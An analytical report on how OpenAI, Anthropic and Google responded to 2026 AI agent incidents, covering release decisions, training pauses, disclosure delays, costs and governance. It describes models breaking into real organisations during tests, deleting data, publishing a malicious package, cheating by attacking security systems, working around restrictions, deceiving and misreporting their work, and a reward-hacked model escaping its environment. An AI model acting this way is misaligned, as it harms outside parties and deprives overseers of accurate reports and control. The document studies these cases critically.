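On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model wherever its new security controls were not yet in place. By 1 September it had confirmed the rating, the first time it had rated a model Critical. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September.

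The framework allows OpenAI to release a model rated Critical, but requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI itself decides whether those safeguards are strong enough. It concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that they were, and described how it would divide access. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by vetted defenders in its Daybreak programme. Everybody else would get the rest of the model with additional checks. These checks might also stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

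OpenAI supported its decision with tests of the model's behaviour. One gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to cheat in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol.

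These are large improvements, but they don't show that Astra was safe to release. It still complied with about one request in 12, which left OpenAI's other safeguards to stop those requests. A perfect score in a limited test can also miss rare failures, since a model that behaves well in 300 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. OpenAI also chose the tests and judged the results. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

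The framework also failed to prevent the July attack, in which OpenAI models broke into five services. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated no earlier model above High, the level below Critical. A capability rating gives little warning of what a model will try to do, especially when the developer has switched off its safeguards. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it needs to go beyond the current framework.

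OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and to Codex, its coding agent, in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that it had decided not to. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also used outside tools and services without permission, in some cases when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

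Jain described this as a trade-off. The new model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. But an agent that keeps going despite obstacles may treat a missing permission as just another obstacle. Customers pay for this persistence, so it contributes to both the commercial pressure and the safety problem.

The two decisions are consistent on safety grounds. OpenAI could separate most of GPT-6 Astra's cyber danger from the rest of the product and restrict the risky functions to a few people. It could not do that with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a tendency to exceed instructions and misreport the result can appear in any task, including booking a flight. Misreporting is particularly serious because it hides other errors from the user.

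OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back the successor. Withholding GPT-6 Astra would have left the company without a new flagship, but by late September it was already selling Astra, so withholding the successor meant giving up only the improvement. The harm would also have fallen more directly on OpenAI, since its own customers would have had to deal with an agent that ignored their limits. In the decision rule, M was smaller and λ was larger. A release would also have been harder to defend because OpenAI had disclosed the government site incidents only three days earlier.

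"Cancelled" may also be too strong. Jain said OpenAI would find the cause, correct it with more RL and build later GPT-6 models on the same base. In November the company listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it holds back when it needs more time. Customers may get much of the same model under another name, which would be reasonable if the fix works.

### Learning through use

Much of what OpenAI did after July fits a common argument for carrying on. According to this argument, problems appear only when somebody runs a system, so a developer learns more from a limited release followed by repairs than from leaving the model unused, which doesn't make it safer.

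OpenAI has described a fault of this kind, which it found while using a newer model internally. Its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. The newer model, built for long tasks, often kept trying and looked for ways around the restriction. This would have been hard to predict from the older models or from short tests.

The argument is strongest for rare errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes a particular serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, the mistake will happen about ten times on the first day. The developer can then study and fix it, provided somebody notices and reports it.

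The events of September also support the argument. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environment and testing it against simulated attacks, but an ordinary search task still exposed a gap that waiting would not have revealed.

However, OpenAI found most of its problems without releasing anything. The July attack and the September escape both happened during testing or training, and internal tests exposed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it. OpenAI found the weaknesses in its research environment by deliberately looking for them during a pause. While one activity was paused, it could still run models for another purpose. A developer can run a model thousands of times without giving it to customers or letting it reach anybody else's systems, so releasing it and waiting are not the only options.

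Testing can still hurt outsiders if it isn't properly contained. Hugging Face, the German forum and the people whose images ended up on photo-sharing sites had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Like the people whose messages sit in a Muse user's inbox, they bore a risk for somebody else's benefit. Most of them could not have refused, because they didn't know about the test.

OpenAI could answer that outsiders benefit indirectly. In its August account of the attack, it warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. It could argue that if such attacks are coming anyway, it is better for the first ones to come from a company that will admit to them and help with the repairs. OpenAI's search for weaknesses did help others by leading to the disclosure of a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's maintainers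 released updated versions.

But OpenAI made that discovery while testing its own systems and didn't need to break into anyone else's. Security companies ask permission before they test a client's defences, and AI developers could do the same. OpenAI now says that training and most testing don't need the internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, which undermines any claim that live access was necessary. If so, OpenAI could have built its stored copy of the web before July, and it exposed outsiders to risk while learning little that it couldn't have learned more safely.

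The case for learning through use supports giving Astra's cyber functions to a small group of testers who know what they are getting. It gives weaker support to a general release, because an agent that works for a willing customer can still interfere with a stranger's website. OpenAI sells agents such as Dots that browse the live web for their users. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training, which is a fair reason to treat them differently from finished products. But that difference depends on how well the training works, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying within its limits shortly before its planned release.

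### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI said in August that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Its sales show no sign of serious damage. 北京商报 reported that the September pause applied only to internal work and that ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept running. OpenAI also kept launching products at "breakneck speed", according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

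The available revenue figures are run rates, which scale up current revenue to a full year. OpenAI's finance chief put the run rate for 2025 at more than $20 billion. In August 2026 The Business Times reported more than $40 billion, and on 29 September Axios reported nearly $70 billion. The Axios figure is unconfirmed. It comes from unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the August figure may have been out of date, or the two figures may measure different things. Even if the true September figure was well below $70 billion, there is no sign in these reports that pausing training hurt sales.

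The halts will cost OpenAI revenue later if they delay its next model. If the revenue run rate is $50 billion a year, the next model would raise it by 10%, and the halts delay that model by 50 days, OpenAI would lose about $0.7 billion, or 1.4% of a year's revenue. Fifty days is roughly the time from the discovery of the July attack to 28 August, plus the 11 days in September. If the model would raise revenue by 50%, the loss would be $3.4 billion. Both figures leave out customers who move to a rival for good. They also assume that each day of halted training delays the model by a day, which is probably too pessimistic because other work continued.

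Monitoring may cost OpenAI more than the pauses. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If it spends $3.4 billion a year on running those models, monitoring costs about $0.7 billion. That is as much as the delay in the smaller example, but it recurs every year. Monitoring probably also does more for safety than an 11-day halt, because it continues after training resumes.

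Investors do not seem to have been deterred either. On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Investors had not necessarily agreed to that valuation.

If the valuation is roughly right, it helps explain why OpenAI was willing to pause even though it believed it was in a race. One per cent of $1.4 trillion is $14 billion, several times the cost of the delay in either example. A second attack like the one in July could easily have shaken investors' confidence enough to lower the valuation by that much, so a short halt to training was worth its cost as a precaution. A long halt would have been harder to justify, because investors who pay such a price expect rapid growth.

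## Anthropic: safety warnings, partial pauses and a record share sale

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is OpenAI's chief rival. Researchers who had left OpenAI over safety concerns founded it in 2021. Its leaders have warned investors at length about the dangers of AI and structured the company so that outside shareholders cannot force them to put profit first. Anthropic is probably the developer most likely to give up a lot of money for safety after an incident. In the summer of 2026 it paused parts of its testing and training, but it kept releasing models, and in November investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares.

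### Four break-ins during testing

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for something similar. By the next day it had found three cases, which it published on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each test asked a Claude model to find information hidden in a fictional company's network. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the test environment, the models had unintended internet access, and they broke into real organisations. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which its first search had missed.

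- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
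- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That finding does not include an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

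Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. At first it considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation and seemed to believe it. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said about its own beliefs. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the target was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to reasoning biased towards finishing the task, and to recklessness.

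How long a company should wait depends on what caused the break-ins. If the cause was an open internet connection, Anthropic could close it and carry on. But if the model explains away evidence of harm, it will do the same in the next environment, and finding out why may take months. Anthropic searched the model's training for a single cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took seriously harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm a real target. Anthropic also found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked the three main incidents. OpenAI made the same defence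 of its own products. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that outsiders could not check such claims while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 record and hired METR to investigate independently.

### What Anthropic stopped, and when

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It restarted its internal tests after a short pause and let outside contractors resume once they had accepted stricter rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company also paused its higher-risk RL environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the post, but some environments stayed paused until staff could check them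 or the monitoring improved. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that only one other leading developer, OpenAI, had previously revealed a training pause.

There was a good reason to choose those environments. In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or could be solved by it. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tried in the same simulations behaved as badly. The experiment shows that faulty tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, though it doesn't prove that they caused the summer's break-ins. A pause gives staff time to find such tasks.

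Anthropic had made a bigger sacrifice in the spring, before it knew about any of the break-ins. In early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before resuming that work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than a tenth of them.

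These measures are better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to slow down than the summer pauses, because Anthropic took them when there was no public scandal. But they did not protect outsiders from its tests. Anthropic admits that the security work overlooked evaluations, especially those that contractors ran. At least one of the break-ins happened in April, during that work.

New models kept coming out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, published scores for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, the day Anthropic identified the three break-ins. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, one day after Anthropic described its pauses. Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Three weeks earlier, Casar had asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training or releases until METR finished its review. Opus 5.5 almost certainly came out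 before then, because Anthropic was still planning the review on 31 August and METR's initial agreement runs for eight weeks.

Anthropic could reply that holding back a better-behaved model leaves customers with a worse one. That argument is sensible if the new model replaces the old one and does similar work. It weakens as models grow more capable, because less frequent mistakes can do more damage. A 30% failure rate in a simulation of a known incident also leaves plenty to investigate.

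### The pledge Anthropic dropped in February

No rule required Anthropic to wait. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

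The argument for the change is that a company that waits alone would lose customers to a close rival, which might cause much of the same harm. Anthropic took a similar position on slowing down in its October prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic also warns in the filing that other developers may not adopt similar safeguards and that its own approach cannot remove the risk this creates, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

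Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The headline is fair, because the promise to pause was useful when rivals were close, and the new policy exempts that situation. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without losing much, so it hardly needs a promise. Anthropic also judges for itself how big its lead is.

Still, a pledge means little if the company would abandon it under pressure, and one can argue that Anthropic was being honest about what it would do. Its actions over the summer partly support this defence. Anthropic paused some of its training without a pledge requiring it to, while OpenAI's products were gaining on Anthropic's. But it also chose how much to stop and for how long, as critics of voluntary pauses would expect.

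The new policy relies more on disclosure, with Anthropic publishing safety goals and periodic risk reports. In August it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It also revealed that its filters against bioweapon requests had not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These reports help outsiders judge the company, but they don't require it to stop anything.

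### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that had sold shares in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors can sue over a risk they were not told about, so companies have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, and the length is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Unusually, though, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and adds that people within the organisation share this concern.

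Anthropic warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models also write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could weaken the work meant to keep it under control. The summer's break-ins are a modest example of the first danger, since the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and nobody intervened.

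Anthropic also prepares its shareholders for decisions they may dislike. An early copy of the filing says the company's structure could lead to choices "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This warning protects the company if it delays a release but doesn't commit it to doing so. Anthropic calls its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns unclear, but doesn't say how much it spends on it. In September it said that safety had received about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That is low for a company with these fears, though some safety work needs people more than computing power.

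Anthropic's most revealing warning for the decision rule is that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer's accident costs five equally large developers a total of $10 billion in lost business. The developer responsible loses only $2 billion of that, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Its four rivals lose the other $8 billion and can do little to prevent it, however careful they are. This gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want rules that bind every developer, and it reduces the commercial reward for being careful alone.

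### The $80.7 billion loss and the computing bill

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of the loss was not cash, so it doesn't show that the company couldn't afford a pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares, so the recorded loss grew as Anthropic became more valuable. If an investor lends $1 billion and the shares it can claim rise in value to $3 billion, accounting rules make the company record a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no cash.

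The operating result, which compares revenue with the cost of running the business, is a better guide. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, but an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter. According to thezvi, third-quarter revenue reached $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies adjusted operating income of about $1.8 billion. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, so it makes the business look more profitable than the measure used for the second quarter would. On either measure, Anthropic was making money from its operations by the time it paused part of its training.

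Its computing contracts are a more serious constraint. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* lists the following commitments:

| Supplier | Committed spending, $bn | Runs until |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | 2029 |
| Google | about 114.5 | July 2033 |
| Amazon | 110 | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | May 2033 |

These four contracts total about $390 billion, and Anthropic has others. Anthropic removed the overall total from the public filing, but an earlier draft of the prospectus gave at least $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion, which mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

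Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month under its SpaceXAI contract once SpaceXAI has delivered all the computing capacity, probably in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is $37.2 billion a year, so if all the capacity stood idle for two weeks, Anthropic would waste about $1.4 billion.

A training pause would waste much less. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic runs its computing power as a single pool and that its customers want more than it can supply. Machines that stop training can often serve customers instead, and may bring in extra revenue. The full payments had also not begun in the summer.

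Anthropic's partial pause in the summer may have wasted roughly $180 million of computing, or about 1% of third-quarter revenue. Training, research and internal use cost the company at least $5.9 billion in computing in the first half of the year, or about $230 million a week. The estimate assumes that the paused environments accounted for a fifth of that spending and that the machines stood idle for four weeks. The fifth is a guess, but even if the pause had halted all of this work, the waste would have been about $0.9 billion.

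Anthropic's capacity contracts do little to discourage a pause of a few weeks, but they are a strong reason not to fall a year behind, because they are sized for a much larger business than it has now. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $67 billion, so it has to grow by about half just to cover those deals, and it probably can't do that with its current models. It is also vulnerable to losing customers, as two of them provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 and neither had a long-term contract, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

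### Who can put safety before profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities to serve that purpose. The law allows directors to make that choice but doesn't specify how much profit a given reduction in risk is worth.

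Two groups hold most of the power over those directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. It cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but it could replace directors until the board was willing to dismiss him. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors appointed by the Trust have formed a majority since April 2026.

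The seven co-founders control most other matters. Through Founder LLC, they hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* confirms from the amended prospectus. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. By thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither is known mainly for work on AI safety.

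Under this arrangement, public investors could all vote for faster growth and still lose, so Anthropic's leaders can't blame impatient shareholders if they release a model too early. But the founders have money at stake. Each holds roughly 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which leaves each with about $4 billion, but a founder who hopes to do good with the other $16 billion still has a reason to want a high share price. Suppliers also limit their freedom, because Amazon and Google will expect payment whatever the board decides about safety.

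### The sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The company and existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic's part was about $79.4 billion before fees. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 17% above the offer price.

Anthropic's share sale is a record, ahead of SpaceX's in June, as long as both totals either include or exclude the extra shares that banks may buy. Press reports give SpaceX's total as both $75 billion and $86 billion. The gap is about 15%, the usual size of the banks' option, so the larger figure probably includes those shares. Anthropic's banks have a similar option, which would bring its total to $93.5 billion if they use all of it.

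Investors bought the shares with 93 pages of warnings available to them. They may have taken the risk seriously and still expected to profit, because most of the harm in a catastrophe would fall on other people. A first-day rise in the share price is also common, because banks tend to set the offer price slightly low.

The share sale made it easier for Anthropic to pause. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and with the new money it could cover the five large computing deals for about two years without any revenue. Anthropic can no longer say that it would run out of money if it paused for a few months, though it can still say that a rival would overtake it.

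### Whether a careful developer has to stay at the front

Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Since he still builds AI, he presumably thinks his company's participation lowers that figure. The argument is that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to be among the leaders. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic's belief that it could not lead on safety with theory alone and had to build advanced models. A leading developer can study the newest dangers first, and governments and rivals are more likely to listen to it.

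This argument has some merit. The biased reasoning in Mythos 5 was worse than anything Anthropic had reported in its earlier models, and the company could not have studied the fault without a model that had it. By the available counts, Anthropic also did less damage than OpenAI. It found four cases in a very wide search, while OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organisations. But the two companies may have run different numbers of tests and defined incidents differently.

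The argument leaves out a careful developer's effect on its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic can each cite the other as a reason to hurry. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist said he felt an urgency to prepare for similar development elsewhere, and Anthropic is doing much of that development. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not succeed.

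Even a small effect of this kind can decide whether a careful developer should stay. Suppose a careless developer causes an average of 0.06 disasters a year, a careful one causes 0.04, and one careful developer has three careless rivals. If the careful developer leaves and a careless one takes over its work, the total is 0.24 disasters a year. If it stays and has no effect on its rivals, the total is 0.22, so staying is better. But if competition from it raises each rival's figure to 0.07, the total is 0.25, and leaving is better. Staying becomes harmful once it adds more than about 0.007 to each rival's figure, a change too small to measure directly. If the careful developer instead persuades its rivals to be more careful, the benefit of staying grows just as quickly.

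Since nobody can measure it directly, one has to look for signs. These would count against Anthropic's argument:

- rivals shorten their safety testing when Anthropic releases a model;
- Anthropic loosens its own rules whenever a competitor catches up;
- it causes as much harm as its rivals for the same amount of testing;
- other developers ignore its safety practices, or adopt them only when a law requires it;
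- independent researchers with access to other companies' models make the same safety discoveries just as early.

The record so far is mixed. The February policy change fits the second description, since the new exemption applies when a competitor is close. As for Anthropic's influence, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk echoed Amodei's call in September for a coordinated slowdown, but endorsing one requires little sacrifice until a company actually slows down. OpenAI also influenced Anthropic in July, when its disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might not have found its break-ins for some time, because none of the affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

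Even if the argument is right, it is only a reason not to abandon the frontier for good, and a developer can wait several weeks without doing that. Anthropic paused some of its riskiest training in the summer, and thezvi still considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available after its release in September. The pause was only partial, so this doesn't show how far a complete halt would have set Anthropic back. But Anthropic would need a better reason than the danger of falling behind to explain why it could not have delayed Opus 5.5 for METR.

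## Google and OpenAI: how late the public learns of an incident

Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins six days after identifying them. Google had a similar incident in May 2026, during tests by the same contractor, but confirmed it only in September, after a newspaper found out. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had opened non-public files on a health portal. During these delays, customers and investors were judging Google and OpenAI on incomplete information.

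### Two delays

The contractor, Irregular, is a Tel Aviv company that tests AI models for security risks before their release. In May it gave Google's model, Gemini, a hacking exercise against a fictional company. Gemini had internet access that it was not supposed to have, and it entered protected systems at three real companies. Google confirmed this on Friday 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it realised the companies were real, and that it did them no harm. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the three companies had been told, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

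Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that OpenAI had asked a model it was still training and evaluating to research public spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it entered a non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It ran commands there, read internal files and saved some of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records.

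The incident happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, while reviewing its records after the attack on Hugging Face, and emailed a publicly listed government address on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public roughly two weeks later. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists the case under 24 September.

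| | Gemini | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised action | May | 18 June |
| Developer knew | by late July | August |
| Public knew | 18 September | about 24 September |
| Days until the developer knew | up to 91 | 44–74 |
| Days from then until the public knew | at least 49 | 24–54 |
| Total days | 110–140 | about 98 |

The ranges are wide because some exact dates are not public. The late July date in Google's row comes from Irregular, which says it told all the affected developers then, but Google may have known earlier.

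At least half of OpenAI's 84-day delay passed before the company noticed anything. If it had emailed the government on the day it found out, the delay would have been 10 to 40 days shorter. To eliminate the rest, it would have needed better monitoring in June.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the response was also poor because staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts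 instead of ministers.

OpenAI seems to have improved. It now monitors models in real time during training, which Kwon said allowed it to report a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. It is also searching about 50 petabytes of old data for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A full year of this would cost about $180 million, less than half a per cent of even the lower estimate of OpenAI's revenue run rate, so the company could have afforded to search its records much earlier.

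### Google's releases during the silence

*Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (Tauschek and Wong, 2026) reports that Google introduced Gemini 3.8 Flash and a version for cybersecurity work in the week of 31 August. The technology site iClarified dates the launch to 2 September. By then Google had known about the break-ins for at least a month, and the public did not learn of them for another 16 days. According to a headline on Fortune's *Gemini* page, Google released four Flash models in 106 days. If the last was 3.8 Flash, the first came out on 19 May, so Google released most or all of them between the incident and its confirmation.

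Google was under commercial pressure that summer. In June it lost two prominent researchers, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, its shares fell about 6%, and its flagship model was late, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). This gave Google a reason to avoid more bad news, but there is no direct evidence that the pressure influenced its decision, and Google gave a different reason.

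Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). The restriction may not have been a response to the incident, which had become public 12 days earlier. Google had probably settled the terms before the newspaper report, and it may just have been following what was becoming normal practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both restricted their strongest cyber capabilities at the start of September.

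### Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents

Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported agent incidents. By 30 October the ledger listed 59, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Google and OpenAI both took longer than that to disclose.

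The disclosures also lacked detail. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the 59 incidents (about 14) and gave the exact model and version in 12% (about seven). Manifold benefits commercially if agents look dangerous and their makers look secretive, so an independent count would be useful, though it is fairly easy to check whether a company named its model.

The median is harder to interpret because it leaves out incidents that nobody disclosed, which would raise it. If companies had kept another 20 incidents secret, the median over all 79 would be the 40th shortest delay instead of the 30th. If they had kept more than 59 secret, most incidents would never have become public, so there would be no median delay. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a separate list that also relies mostly on public reports, warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did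 not report or did not catch. Two of the incidents on the list came from companies that would share them only anonymously.

Recent incidents also bias the figure downwards, because those that companies are slow to disclose are not yet in the ledger. An incident on 1 September can be in a ledger that ends on 30 October only if the company disclosed it within 59 days.

Measuring the delay from the agent's first action, as Manifold does, also creates a bias in the other direction, because a company that searches its old records and reports what it finds will look slow. In September, Anthropic reported a break-in from January, which makes its record look worse than if it had never searched. Two figures would be more useful, one for how long companies take to notice an incident and one for how long they then take to report it. Slow detection would call for better monitoring, while slow reporting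 would suggest that companies have too little reason to disclose incidents.

### What silence is worth to a company

A company has little reason to disclose an incident if the news would cost it money and nobody else is likely to reveal it. As an invented example, suppose that announcing an incident would cost a developer $500 million in lost business, and that the story has a 20% chance of coming out anyway. If the loss is the same either way, staying quiet costs $100 million on average, $400 million less than announcing it. Staying quiet stops being worthwhile only if being found out would cost at least five times as much as announcing the incident.

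A company that can keep an incident secret has less reason to pause, because it bears a smaller share of the harm (λ). In the invented example that introduced the decision rule, λ was 0.3 and a delay was worth $1.5 billion to the company. If half of that share depends on the public finding out, and the chance of that is 20%, λ falls to 0.18 and the delay is worth $0.9 billion, although the danger to everyone else is the same.

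By this reasoning, Google had a rather weak case for staying silent. Three other developers had disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests by early August, and journalists were asking who else was affected, so exposure was likely. Google may have misjudged that risk, or it may have thought the incident was too minor to announce.

Investors may not have reacted much to the news. Alphabet raised its planned capital spending in July, before the public knew, and left the new range unchanged in October, a month after the confirmation. Three break-ins without reported harm are minor compared with roughly $200 billion of spending.

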